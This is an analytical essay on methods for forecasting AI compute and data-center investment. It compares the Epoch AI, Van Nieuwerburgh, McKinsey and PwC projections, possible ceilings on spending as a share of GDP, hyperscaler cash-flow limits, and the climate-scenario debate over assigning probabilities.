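Epoch AI's 80 percent intervals leave out uncertainty about investment, the most uncertain input, because each scenario fixes investment in advance. Epoch AI estimates that investment in 2030 is uncertain by a factor of about 300, compared with a factor of 3 to 10 for hardware efficiency and run length. However, its published endpoints for investment, $30 billion and $1 trillion, differ by a factor of only 33. Epoch AI may have mistakenly compared the $1 trillion high case with the $3 billion starting point, which is about 300 times smaller.

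Even a 33-fold range in investment would make the intervals much wider. Suppose the 80 percent interval for the compute of the largest run spans a factor of ten when investment is fixed, and investment has an 80 percent chance of falling between $30 billion and $1 trillion. If the two uncertainties are independent and follow bell curves on a log scale, the combined 80 percent interval spans a factor of about 66.

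The omission matters less for Epoch AI's own goal of forecasting how many models exceed a compute threshold. By 2030, most models above 10^26 FLOP are well behind the frontier, so their number depends more on how many models developers release than on the cost of the largest cluster. But investment is the quantity a spending forecast has to estimate. Epoch AI's backtest doesn't make up for the omission, because it extrapolated training compute directly and never tested an investment path.

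### Multiplying planned gigawatts by their cost

Van Nieuwerburgh's calculation is simpler:

total spending = gigawatts built × cost per gigawatt

His March 2026 draft estimates the cost of a typical campus of 200 megawatts (MW). At $11 million per MW, the building costs $2.2 billion, and substations and grid connections add $0.4 billion. He assumes that 70 percent of the capacity, or 140 MW, goes to AI chips, which cost $40 million per MW, or $5.6 billion. The total is $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt.

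Announced and planned projects could add as much as 200 GW in the United States between 2026 and 2032, at a cost of $8.2 trillion. Spread over eight years, that is about $1.03 trillion a year, or 2.8 percent of US GDP if GDP grows 5 percent a year in current dollars. Two later versions give different results.

| Version | US capacity | Spending, 2025–2032 | Average share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
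| March 2026 | Up to 200 GW by 2032 | $8.2 trillion | 2.8 percent |
| September 2026 | 183 GW by 2032, plus 118 GW completed later | $10.3 trillion | 3.6 percent |
| October 2026 | 188 GW by 2032 | Nearly $9 trillion | 3.2 percent |

The cost per gigawatt did not cause the September increase. Van Nieuwerburgh recalculated the equipment cost from the roughly 1,170 chip racks that a 200 MW campus can power and again got $5.6 billion.

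The increase came from unfinished projects. At $41 billion per gigawatt, the 183 GW completed by 2032 cost $7.5 trillion, less than the March total. The remaining $2.8 trillion would then be spending by 2032 on the 118 GW that open later, about 58 percent of their full cost. Without the unfinished projects, the share would have fallen to about 2.6 percent of GDP. Van Nieuwerburgh was right to include them, since a campus that opens in 2034 will require heavy spending in 2032. For consistency, the estimate should also exclude anything spent before 2025 on the first projects to open.

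The October figures come from Greenstein (2026), *The 3 Percent Data Center Scenario Is Not a Forecast*. The total fell by more than $1 trillion, even though completed capacity rose by 5 GW, which would add $0.2 trillion. The reason for the fall is unclear. If the cost per gigawatt stayed the same, spending on projects that open after 2032 must have dropped from $2.8 trillion to about $1.3 trillion. Perhaps fewer of those projects were included, or their construction starts later.

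The source of the capacity figures changed too. In March, Van Nieuwerburgh used a national laboratory's map of current and planned data centers. The October version uses what Greenstein calls a "realized-capacity scenario", built from a consulting firm's records of thousands of planned and actual projects. Judging by its name, the scenario probably allows for projects that are never built, which would explain why completed capacity is lower than in the March version.

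### Will developers build that much?

CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says* describes the 183 GW as a conservative estimate, but it does not look conservative next to other projections. Added to the roughly 57 GW already installed in the United States, it would bring the total to 240 GW by 2032. Latitude Media's *BNEF nearly doubled its forecast for US data center power demand* reports that the research firm BloombergNEF expects 194 GW by 2035. BloombergNEF also has a higher forecast based on AI chip sales. According to Utility Dive, this forecast is 63 GW above the other by 2033, so it may come close to Van Nieuwerburgh's path.

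Power supply provides another check on the projection. BloombergNEF estimates that the US grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data-center demand in one year. Seven years at that rate would supply 70 GW of the projection's 183 GW, so the other 113 GW would have to come from elsewhere. Developers have announced 124 GW of gas plants at data-center sites, but BloombergNEF could find target opening dates for only 56 percent of this capacity, about 69 GW. The projection therefore requires much faster grid connections or nearly all of the announced gas plants.

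Planned capacity is also a poor guide to what developers will finish, because they often apply for power at more sites than they intend to use. McKinsey's *Powering AI* finds that requests for large grid connections are nine times the new demand it projects for 2030. Even the contracted projects and those likely to go ahead within a year add up to twice that demand.

Greenstein considers 1.6 percent of GDP plausible, which is half of the October estimate. That seems low. Goldman Sachs estimates that US AI investment is already 1.8 percent of GDP in 2026, so an average of 1.6 percent over the eight years would require the share to stop rising almost immediately. But an average of 3.2 percent would require an average of about 3.7 percent from 2027 to 2032, even if 2025 had matched 2026. An average between the two seems more likely than either.

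The March calculation also omits the cost of replacing each campus's chips, which may be necessary after about four years. If developers add 25 GW a year and replace the equipment after four years, they would have to re-equip 100 GW by 2032. At $28 billion per gigawatt, this would add $2.8 trillion and raise the March estimate from 2.8 to about 3.8 percent of GDP.

CNA reports Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that the AI industry would need about $3.7 trillion in yearly revenue by 2032 to earn the expected return on the buildout. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $100 billion a year, so revenue would have to grow roughly 80 percent annually.

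### Two sets from consultancies

Consulting firms publish many of the most widely quoted totals. Their clients include companies that build, finance and supply data centers, and the firms usually disclose less about their methods than academic researchers do. The table compares McKinsey's cases from April 2025 with those in PwC's *Global investment in AI infrastructure to hit US$31.6 trillion through 2050* (2026). The forecasting firm Oxford Economics did the modelling for the PwC report.

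| | McKinsey | PwC |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2025 to 2030 | 2026 to 2050 |
| What the total counts | Data centers for AI worldwide, including power generation and transmission | Data-center buildings and equipment in 46 countries and territories |
| Low case | $3.7 trillion, with 78 GW added | About $22 trillion, with slower growth |
| Middle case | $5.2 trillion, with 125 GW added | $31.6 trillion |
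| High case | $7.9 trillion, with 205 GW added | Almost $50 trillion, with faster AI adoption |
| High case divided by low case | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Replacement of equipment | AI chips every four years | Every four to six years |
| Other cases | None | Tighter export controls; more demand for domestic data centers |

The replacement assumptions come from MUFG's *Projected 5 Year AI CapEx Spend Larger than Most Global Economies* (2025), which reproduces McKinsey's notes, and from PwC's *Data centre outlook*. They affect PwC's total most. PwC projects that computing equipment will rise from 70 percent of yearly investment today to 93 percent by 2050, because chips need replacing sooner than buildings. Assuming longer-lasting chips would give a much lower total for the same number of data centers.

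McKinsey lists several uncertainties, including how useful companies find AI, how efficient models become, and whether chips and power arrive on time. Yet each of its three totals is almost exactly $1.1 trillion plus $33 billion for each gigawatt added. The fixed amount may be the cost of replacing chips in existing data centers. In effect, the cases vary only the number of gigawatts, so a reader cannot tell what would happen if, say, chips became cheaper while demand rose.

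"Medium" also means something different in each projection. In the middle case of McKinsey's *Data center demands*, yearly additions grow 19 percent a year, from 13 GW in 2025 to 31 GW in 2030. The Energy Mag's *AI Data Centers to Draw $31.6 Trillion Through 2050, PwC Says* gives PwC's central path as $800 billion in 2026, $1.1 trillion in 2030 and $1.8 trillion in 2050, adjusted for inflation. That is growth of about 8 percent a year until 2030 and 2.5 percent afterwards. Hyperscaler capex has recently grown about 70 percent a year, so both consultancies assume a sharp slowdown in their central cases, while Epoch AI's medium case has the boom continuing until 2030.

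PwC's path looks low at the start. Its $800 billion for all the world's data centers in 2026 is about what five hyperscalers alone are spending that year, although their capex includes some warehouses and other assets. For 2030, Dell'Oro Group expects data-center capex of more than $3 trillion, nearly three times PwC's figure, and inflation explains only a small part of the gap. These two central forecasts of almost the same quantity are further apart than PwC's low and high 25-year totals.

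Totals over many years can also hide large changes in yearly investment. In PwC's export-control case, yearly investment falls to roughly $550 billion by 2030, about half the central path, and then recovers as supply chains adapt. The total through 2050 is $25.5 trillion, only 19 percent below the central case, but the drop could still bankrupt a chipmaker or lender in 2030.

### Strengths of the method

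Readers can see a scenario's assumptions and change them. Van Nieuwerburgh published his capacity and cost figures separately, so the adjustment for replacing chips took only a line or two of arithmetic. A reader who expects certain projects to be cancelled or certain chips to cost more has no comparable way to adjust a fitted volatility of 0.307.

Scenarios also make it easier to apply limits that a time-series model leaves out. The random walk fitted to hyperscaler capex gave a 4 percent chance that five companies would spend more than US GDP in 2030. Epoch AI found a similar problem in its high case, where cumulative hardware purchases for training reach $13 trillion by 2030, almost half of US GDP in 2025, even after it halved the largest cluster because of the power required. It could apply that limit because its projection ties spending to a number of chips, which need electricity.

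Finally, a modeller can make inputs move together without estimating correlations from four years of data. In Epoch AI's high case, a boom brings both larger clusters and more developers near the frontier, as it probably would. But Epoch AI uses the same path for price-performance in all three cases and acknowledges that it does not model how investment affects hardware. A boom could change how much computing $1 trillion buys, either by paying for better chips or by driving up the price of scarce ones, as it has with memory.

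### Weaknesses, and what defenders reply

Three cases cover only a few of the ways spending could develop. Epoch AI and McKinsey each offer a slow, a medium and a fast expansion, and neither includes a boom that runs to 2028 and then collapses. PwC's export-control case is the only one described here in which yearly spending falls below its 2026 level, and it falls because of trade policy rather than because investors lose confidence.

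The outer cases can also combine extremes that need not occur together. For its lowest count of models, Epoch AI pairs a $30 billion cluster with only three models a year near the frontier. But if the leading developers stopped scaling up, others could catch up more cheaply, and the number near the frontier might rise. Epoch AI concedes that the combination is not necessarily likely, but says the outer cases are meant to show how low or high the count could plausibly go. That is reasonable as long as readers don't treat the range as a prediction interval. The high case is easier to defend, because optimism about AI would encourage investment, new competitors and faster construction together.

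Readers often take the middle case as a prediction, and the publishers encourage this. McKinsey uses $5.2 trillion throughout its article as the amount AI "will require", although its low case is $1.5 trillion smaller. PwC writes in its headline that investment is set "to hit" $31.6 trillion. Later accounts of Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate left out its conditions. CNA reported that the buildout "will consume" around 3.6 percent of GDP a year, while Columbia Business School's summary of the research gives the March estimate of 2.8 percent. Governments sometimes emphasize a different case. The UK science department, DSIT (2025), gives only the high-demand figure for 2035 in its summary of McKinsey's projections for Britain, 13.6 GW, up from 1.8 GW in 2024, though it adds a general warning that scenario projections are uncertain.

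Greenstein argues that a forecast, unlike a scenario, has to account for how prices, bottlenecks and politics would respond, and has to assign probabilities to the outcomes. He still accepts Van Nieuwerburgh's reason for using a scenario, which is that the paper is mainly about how companies would finance a very large buildout and who would bear the losses. Greenstein thinks that is worth knowing even if they build only half as much. McKinsey gives no probabilities because some critical uncertainties "cannot yet be quantified". That is a fair reason for publishing cases without them, but it also makes it unwise to build an article around a single case.

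The best argument for scenarios is that they help planners look for decisions that work reasonably well in many futures. *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026) recommends this over searching for a single most likely case. Its example is a public power company in Washington State that relied on an inaccurate forecast of electricity demand. In July 1983, it announced that it could not pay $2.25 billion in bonds, and bondholders' investments lost nearly 90 percent of their value. A utility deciding how many power plants to build for data centers today faces a similar risk, and would need to test its plans against falling demand as well as slow, medium and fast growth.

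## How far can compute spending rise as a share of output?

Spending on AI compute cannot outgrow the economy forever, so both probabilistic and scenario-based long-run forecasts depend on how large a share of output it can take. The random walk fitted to hyperscaler capex has no upper limit, so in some of its simulations five companies spend more than the whole US economy produces. Scenarios often include a limit without stating it. In PwC's central path, for example, spending grows about as fast as ordinary output after 2030, which keeps its share roughly steady for twenty years.

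### How soon growth reaches a ceiling

If the growth rates stay constant, the time it takes to reach a ceiling is

years = ln(ceiling ÷ current share) ÷ (ln(1 + spending growth) − ln(1 + GDP growth))

If compute spending starts at 2 percent of GDP and grows 50 percent a year while GDP grows 4 percent, it reaches 5 percent of GDP in two and a half years. The natural logarithm of the share rises by 0.405 − 0.039 = 0.366 a year, and going from 2 to 5 percent requires a rise of ln 2.5, or 0.916. The table gives the number of years for other ceilings and growth rates.

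| Spending growth per year | Years to 5% of GDP | Years to 10% | Years to 20% | Years to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.4 | 11.2 | 16.1 | 27.3 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 10.7 |
| 70% | 1.9 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 8.0 |

If spending grows 50 percent a year, doubling the ceiling delays the date when spending reaches it by less than two years, but has a much larger effect on the level of spending afterwards. Goldman Sachs' estimates imply a US GDP of about $32 trillion in 2026, which would be $56 trillion in 2040 at 4 percent growth. Spending in 2040 would then be $2.8 trillion with a ceiling of 5 percent, $5.6 trillion with 10 percent and $11 trillion with 20 percent. These figures are the same whether spending grows 50 or 70 percent a year before reaching the ceiling. A better estimate of the ceiling would therefore improve a forecast for 2040 more than a more precise estimate of current growth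 would.

### A model with a built-in ceiling

A time-series model can respect a ceiling if the forecaster transforms the data first. For a share s and a ceiling L, define

x = log(s ÷ (L − s))

As s rises from zero to L, x runs from minus infinity to plus infinity, so a random walk in x always keeps the share between zero and L. The forecaster fits the drift and volatility to x, simulates future paths of x as before, and converts each value back with s = L ÷ (1 + e^(−x)). Growth slows as the share nears the ceiling. When s is half of L, a small step in x raises the logarithm of the share by only half as much as when s is tiny.

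The forecaster still has to choose the ceiling L, because early data are no more useful for estimating it than they were for estimating the ceiling of the S-shaped curve. While s is far below L, L − s is nearly equal to L, so x is approximately log s − log L. Changing L therefore shifts every year's x by nearly the same amount, and the yearly changes, which determine the drift and volatility, stay almost the same.

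Hyperscaler capex shows how little the data help in estimating the ceiling. Wachter and Wachter put the five companies' worldwide capex at 0.6 percent of US GDP in 2022 and a forecast 2.4 percent in 2026. The table shows the model fitted to those two values under different ceilings, with each path extended without shocks.

| Assumed ceiling (% of US GDP) | Fitted share in 2025 (actual: 1.2) | Share in 2030 | Share in 2035 |
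|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.8 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 6.1 | 9.2 |
| 30 | 1.7 | 8.1 | 21 |
| None | 1.7 | 9.6 | 54 |

The four paths' projections for 2025 are much closer to one another than to the actual share, so the record doesn't help us choose among these ceilings. By 2035, the highest projection is 11 times the lowest.

A ceiling also makes the forecast look more precise than the evidence supports. With a known volatility of 0.3 and an estimated drift, the 95 percent interval for 2030 runs from 1.8 to 51 percent of GDP without a ceiling, and from 2.3 to 8.9 percent with a ceiling of 10 percent. Nearly all of the narrowing is at the top, and it comes from the assumed ceiling, not the data.

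The forecast also depends on how spending approaches the ceiling. A simpler method lets the share grow at its old rate until it reaches the ceiling, then holds it there. With a ceiling of 10 percent, this gives 9.6 percent of GDP in 2030 instead of 6.1. Neither method allows for overshooting, which is common in investment booms. After the housing boom, for example, US housing investment fell by about half, from 6.2 to 3.0 percent of GDP, according to Slok.

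### Cotra's ceiling for a single training run

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report set a ceiling on the cost of the most expensive training run, not on total AI spending. The projection starts at $1 billion in 2025, in 2020 dollars. Epoch AI's summary of the report gives a doubling time of two years after 2025 and a cap of 1 percent of the GDP of the largest country. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* (2023) gives 2.5 years for the doubling time in Cotra's best-guess spreadsheet, possibly because growth slows as spending nears the cap. After reaching the cap, spending grows 3 percent a year along with GDP.

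If the cost of a training run doubles every two years, it reaches 1 percent of US GDP around 2042. If it doubles every 2.5 years, it reaches that level around 2047. Cotra's 1 percent cap therefore has little effect on her projections for the 2020s and 2030s but determines projected spending in the second half of the century.

Cotra justified the 1 percent cap by comparison with megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) put that project's peak spending at 0.4 percent of US GDP a year, or about $122 billion in today's economy. NASA received about 0.8 percent at the height of the Apollo program, equivalent to $244 billion.

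These precedents show what a government has been willing to spend on a single goal without expecting a profit. They are weaker evidence of what companies will spend when they expect to earn the money back. Goldman Sachs estimates total AI investment in the United States at 1.8 percent of GDP in 2026, more than double the Apollo share, though no single training run comes close to Apollo's share.

### Davidson's ceiling for all AI computing

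Davidson's model covers the computing of the whole world. It assumes that governments and technology companies will at some point "wake up" to the value of advanced AI and then expand computing as fast as they can. From then on, Davidson expects chip production to be the limit, not willingness to pay, so his growth rate comes from evidence on how quickly industries can expand:

- The revenue of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, grew 14 to 29 percent a year over different periods.
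- Munitions production in the Second World War mostly grew 20 to 45 percent a year.
- A chip factory takes two to five years to build, which implies growth of 14 to 35 percent a year if the number of factories doubles in that time.

Davidson turned these into three rough ranges and averaged their midpoints to get a continuous growth rate of 22 percent a year, equivalent to about 25 percent annual growth. He described the estimates in this part of his report as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data", and would be surprised by a rate below 10 percent or above 40 percent.

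Davidson assumes that annual spending on computing grows until it reaches 10 percent of world output. Wages make up about 60 percent of GDP, and he argues that if AI comes to play a role similar to that of human brains, people might pay a comparable share to rent the chips it runs on. He reduces the 60 percent to 10 to allow for the other costs of running AI and the possibility that AI work is cheaper than human work. For example, if AI did one third of all paid work at half the cost, spending on it would be 10 percent of present output.

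The size of the reduction is a judgement. Parts of Davidson's text still refer to an earlier ceiling of 30 percent, and the argument from wages would support that figure about as well. The choice of ceiling has little effect on his main results, because his model usually reaches human-level AI before spending hits 10 percent, but it would matter a great deal to someone who used the ceiling as a spending forecast for 2050.

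Goldman Sachs estimates that spending will be 0.9 percent of world output in 2026. If output grew 4 percent a year, spending that grew at Davidson's rate would reach 10 percent of output in about 13 years. Spending that grew 70 percent a year, as hyperscaler capex recently has, would get there in about five. The two rates are not quite comparable because Davidson's "spending" is a count of chips and leaves out any rise in their price. If buyers bid up the price of scarce chips, the share could reach 10 percent sooner than his rate suggests.

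Davidson also assumes that the largest training run could use at most a tenth of the computing done worldwide in a year, for example by using 30 percent of the world's chips for four months. If total compute spending were 10 percent of world output, such a run would cost 1 percent of world output. Davidson calculates that Cotra's cap on the cost of a run is only 0.25 percent of world output. Under Davidson's assumption, a run that reached Cotra's cap would still require total compute spending of at least 2.5 percent of world output, nearly double the share that Goldman Sachs expects in 2028.

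### What past booms reached

Goldman Sachs expects AI investment to rise from 1.8 percent of US GDP in 2026 to 2.5 percent in 2027 and 2.8 percent in 2028. For the world, it forecasts 0.9, 1.3 and 1.4 percent. Joseph Briggs, who co-leads its global economics team, considers these levels consistent with earlier buildouts of general-purpose technologies, in which investment peaked at 2 to 5 percent of GDP. He adds that even a large upward revision for 2027 would keep AI investment within that range.

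If GDP grows 4 percent a year, the forecast implies that spending in the United States will grow 44 percent in 2027 but only 16 percent in 2028. If spending instead kept growing 70 percent a year, its share of GDP would reach 2.9 percent in 2027 and 4.8 percent in 2028, nearly the top of the historical range. To predict when growth will slow, Goldman Sachs tracks leading indicators rather than relying on that range. These include imports of chipmaking equipment into Taiwan and South Korea and the rental price of AI chips. In August 2026, all of the indicators were near the top of their range since 2022.

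The range of 2 to 5 percent is also uncertain, because the measured size of a past boom depends heavily on what counts as part of it. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, compares AI with a wider set of booms than the two Slok uses, telecoms and housing.

| Boom | What the figures count | Peak level (% of GDP) | Rise (points of GDP) |
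|---|---|---|---|
| US telecoms, late 1990s (Slok) | Telecom and fiber networks | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| US dot-com boom, 1994–2000 (Aldasoro and colleagues) | All business spending on IT equipment and software | Below 5 | About 2 |
| US housing, to 2005 (Slok) | Housing investment | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Japanese commercial property in the 1980s and Australian mining to 2012 (Aldasoro and colleagues) | Private business investment, in mining only for Australia | Not given | More than 5 each |
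| AI, 2023–2027 (Slok) | Hyperscaler capex, partly forecast | 3.1 in 2027 | 2.5 |
| AI, to mid-2025 (Aldasoro and colleagues) | US data centers and factories for IT hardware | 1 | About 1 |

Investment in the technology boom of the late 1990s peaked at 1.2 percent of GDP if only telecom networks count, and at several times that if all computers and software do. Estimates also differ on whether the AI boom is larger. By Slok's figures, it will have raised investment about six times as much as the telecom boom did, while by Aldasoro and colleagues' figures it was only half as large as the dot-com boom.

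Most of the gap comes from the choice of categories. Slok compares a few companies' worldwide capex, including two years of forecasts, with a narrow category of 1990s investment. Aldasoro and colleagues compare investment in American data centers and factories up to mid-2025 with everything businesses spent on IT. They also find that total IT investment had reached 5 percent of GDP by mid-2025, higher than in 2000, so the level of the last technology boom was not a ceiling on that definition.

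Railways raise a further problem because governments did not measure GDP in the 19th century. Historians have had to reconstruct it, so estimates of GDP are uncertain as well as those of railway spending.

For estimating a ceiling, the rise in investment is a better measure than the peak level of how much extra investment an economy can accommodate within a few years. Two countries could have housing booms of the same size but very different peaks if one normally builds more houses than the other. AI compute spending started from almost nothing, so its rise and its peak level are similar, and the fairest precedents are probably the rises in the last column, which range from 0.4 to more than 5 percentage points.

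Even a precise record of past peaks would not set a ceiling on AI compute spending. If AI were drawn from the same population as five earlier booms, it would have a one in six chance of ending up larger than all of them. AI chips also need replacing much sooner than houses. Because a house lasts for decades, construction can fall by half while the number of houses keeps growing, but a world that relied on AI chips would have to keep buying them. If AI becomes as useful as its developers hope, spending on chips may resemble a running cost, like wages or energy, more than a construction boom.

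### If AI raises output

The main objection to any ceiling based on past shares is that AI could change the economy enough to make those shares irrelevant. If AI raises output, compute spending can grow in dollars without rising as a share. AI could also replace human labor, in which case money that now goes to wages could go to computing, which would raise the share that people are willing to spend. Davidson's 10 percent relies on this second effect.

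Estimates of the first effect vary widely. Wachter and Wachter cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7 percent over ten years. Working backwards from investment, they calculate that current spending implies productivity will rise by a factor of roughly 2.7 if the last dollar companies invest in AI only breaks even. At today's output, a ceiling of 5 percent of US GDP would limit spending to about $1.6 trillion a year. The gain Acemoglu estimates would hardly change that limit, but a 2.7-fold rise in output would lift it to $4.4 trillion.

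Wachter and Wachter's figure is an estimate of what would justify the spending, not a forecast of what AI will deliver. Investors in the late 1990s also spent as though they expected large returns. They may have been right about the technology and still lost money by building too early.

More output could also finance more computing, which would raise output again. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when such a loop would sustain itself. They use elasticities, meaning the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1 percent change in another. In the simplest version, additional training compute makes AI more capable, more capable AI raises output, and part of the output pays for further compute. If investment rises in proportion to output, and nothing else about AI improves, growth accelerates by itself only if

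(elasticity of output to AI capability) × (elasticity of capability to training compute) > 1

In other words, a 1 percent increase in training compute has to raise output by more than 1 percent. The world economy is far from meeting this condition. The stock of AI computing power roughly tripled in 2025, while output grew by a few percent.

Cunningham and colleagues point out that "output" can also mean the revenue of a single AI company, and the loop clearly operates at that level. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and the company has used its growing income and funding to secure more computing. Better algorithms and new products also contributed, so the increase does not show how much revenue an additional chip brings in. But it does explain how AI spending can grow very fast for several years with no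 visible effect on GDP, since the money comes from other parts of the economy and AI spending rises as a share of GDP.

The full condition also includes AI's contribution to its own research, which could make the loop easier to sustain. Cunningham and colleagues have so far calibrated only the research part, because they expect the wider economic loops to be slower. They estimate that each one-point gain on an index of AI capability has recently raised research productivity by about 9 percent. Self-sustaining acceleration would need 15 percent, though the effect seems to be growing.

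Even if past shares of output turn out to be no guide to 2045, they remain relevant to 2029. Companies have to build data centers before any gain in output arrives, so the spending has to come from today's output. American businesses and households invest about 18 percent of GDP, including housing and software. Spending 10 percent of GDP on AI computing would take more than half of that, unless people saved more or foreign investors paid for part of it.

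### Deriving the share from expected returns

A modeller can avoid assuming a ceiling by calculating how much it would be worth investing. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) does this for the world economy. The model has three linked parts:

1. Investment in chips, data centers and research increases the supply of computing and the efficiency with which AI uses it.
2. More computing allows AI to automate more tasks, and to run more "digital workers" on the tasks it can already do.
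3. Digital workers, people and capital produce output, part of which goes back into AI.

The accompanying technical paper, also called *GATE* (2025), describes a hypothetical "social planner" who decides each year how much output to consume and how much to invest in computing, research and other capital. The planner tries to maximize the value of everything the population will ever consume, with later consumption counting for less. The planner invests an additional dollar in AI whenever the future consumption it makes possible is worth more than the consumption given up now. The model therefore calculates the share of output spent on AI instead of taking it as an input.

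Epoch AI reports that investment in computing may exceed 10 percent of world output, about 50 times its level in early 2025. Under the default settings of its model, AI investment immediately reaches 20 percent of world output, or nearly $20 trillion a year.

To see where such numbers come from, suppose full automation would double world output. Getting it one year earlier would then be worth about a year of present output, so spending 20 percent of a year's output to do so looks worthwhile. But if the spending has only a one in ten chance of working, the expected gain is 10 percent of a year's output, which is half the cost. The planner's decision depends almost entirely on how large and how certain the payoff is.

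The basic version of the model makes the payoff large and certain. The planner has perfect foresight, any task can eventually be automated with enough computing and innovation, and AI software can replace human labor without robots or other equipment. Epoch AI calls the immediate 20 percent unrealistic and advises against reading the results as precise predictions.

In the model, building capacity quickly costs more, which discourages sudden jumps in investment. Two optional additions reduce investment further. One makes investors unsure how much compute will be needed for automation and lets them learn over time. The other accounts for research benefits that spill over to competitors, which companies ignore when they decide how much to spend.

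*GATE* leaves out much of what limits real companies. The model's planner can redirect a fifth of world output at will, whereas hyperscalers have to persuade lenders and shareholders. Actual AI investment is around 1 percent of world output. This could be because investors expect much less from AI than the model assumes, or because they expect just as much but are unsure, cannot raise the money, or doubt that they would capture the gains. The model is most useful as a reply to anyone who treats the peaks of past booms as a fixed limit, since it shows that much larger shares could be rational under assumptions that some AI developers hold.

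One of them is Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic. Wachter and Wachter quote him as expecting the industry's infrastructure spending to reach "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029". Three trillion dollars would be about 2.5 percent of world output in 2028, well above Goldman Sachs' 1.4 percent but far below any share in *GATE*.

### Nearer limits on cash

Companies' finances may limit compute spending long before total economic output does. Epoch AI compared the five hyperscalers' cash spending on property and equipment with their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses generate before any investment. Between the second quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, spending grew about 70 percent a year and cash flow about 23 percent. If both trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

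The crossover date varies by company. Oracle had already passed it when Epoch AI made the calculation, and Amazon was reaching it. If the trends continue, Alphabet will reach it in early 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2028. Starting the cash-flow trend earlier moves the combined date by about a quarter either way. Epoch AI does not model how much cash the new data centers will bring in, which matters much more for the years after the crossover.

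At their latest quarterly rate, the five companies spend about $920 billion a year on property and equipment. If their cash flow equaled that amount at the crossover and both trends continued, a year later they would be spending $430 billion a year more than their cash flow. After two years the gap would be almost $1.3 trillion a year, nearly half of their spending.

The hyperscalers have begun to raise outside money. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares and that Amazon sold bonds. Alphabet's sale would cover a fifth of the first year's gap. The companies are well placed to borrow because all five are profitable and, as Aldasoro and colleagues show, the firms leading the boom have historically had much less debt than other firms.

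Private credit, meaning loans from specialized investment funds instead of banks, is unlikely to cover the gap. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that these funds have lent a little over $200 billion to AI-related companies and that the total could reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. Even $600 billion in total outstanding loans would be less than half of the second year's gap. Most of the money would have to come from bonds, share sales and other partners. Lenders charge AI companies about the same interest as they charge other borrowers, while share prices imply exceptional profits. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that either lenders are underestimating the risk or stock investors are overestimating the returns.

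If outside investors refused to fill the gap, capex could still grow as fast as cash flow, though nothing would be left for dividends or buybacks. At 23 percent a year, AI investment would take about six years to rise from 1.8 to 5 percent of US GDP, compared with two years at 70 percent. A cash shortage would therefore slow the rise in this share but not limit how high it could go, unless the shortage caused investors to lose confidence and cut spending outright.

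### How long AI labs can outgrow the industry

The computing power used by individual AI developers can grow faster than the world total only until they use most of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If both companies grow at OpenAI's rate from a combined share of 20 percent, and the world total keeps growing at its current rate, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 percent within five. They reach the limit sooner if Google, Meta and xAI expand their AI labs just as fast.

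For a few years, spending on the largest training runs can grow faster than total compute spending, as the leading labs take over computing that now serves other customers. A forecast that extends the trend from those years would overestimate how fast training costs grow afterward.

Once AI labs use most of the world's computing supply, they could keep quadrupling their compute each year only if total capex more than doubled annually, even as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI starts from $1 trillion in 2027. Doubling every year would bring capex to $8 trillion in 2030, about 6 percent of world output. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the economy dramatically.

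## Can probabilities be given where the record is too short?

Limits on output and cash narrow the range of plausible spending, but they do not show how likely each part of that range is. A forecaster who wants probabilities has to add judgement, or evidence from outside the spending record. Climate researchers argued for years about whether this is legitimate for emissions in 2100, which, like AI spending in 2040, depend on choices nobody has made yet.

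### The dispute over climate scenarios

In 2000, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions in the 21st century. It described scenarios as "neither predictions nor forecasts" and declined to say that any was more likely than another.

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* (2001), arguing that combating global warming requires first assessing how likely it is. The IPCC (2007) later summarized the case for his side, which is that if experts do not supply probabilities, decision-makers will invent their own without the techniques experts use to control well-known biases.

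Grubler and Nakicenovic replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001) that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely. They argued that emissions depend on social systems, which differ fundamentally from natural ones. A hydrologist can count past floods, but this century's energy policies will happen only once. Schneider answered that natural scientists also have to give probabilities for things they cannot measure, according to *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions* (van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues, 2008).

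Van Vuuren and colleagues mention climate modellers who did what Schneider had predicted and calculated probabilities of future warming by giving every emissions scenario the same weight. But the specialists questioned by Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2019) for *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* clearly did not consider all parts of the range of possible emissions equally likely. In 2026, *A weighting framework to improve the use of emissions scenario ensembles* proposed weights to replace the usual practice of counting each scenario equally.

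### The same arguments applied to compute spending

Equal weights would mislead readers of compute projections too. A reader who treats Epoch AI's three scenarios for the largest training cluster of 2030 as equally likely gets an average cost of $410 billion, twice the middle case. Adding a fourth scenario at $600 billion would raise that average to about $460 billion, even though nothing about the world would have changed.

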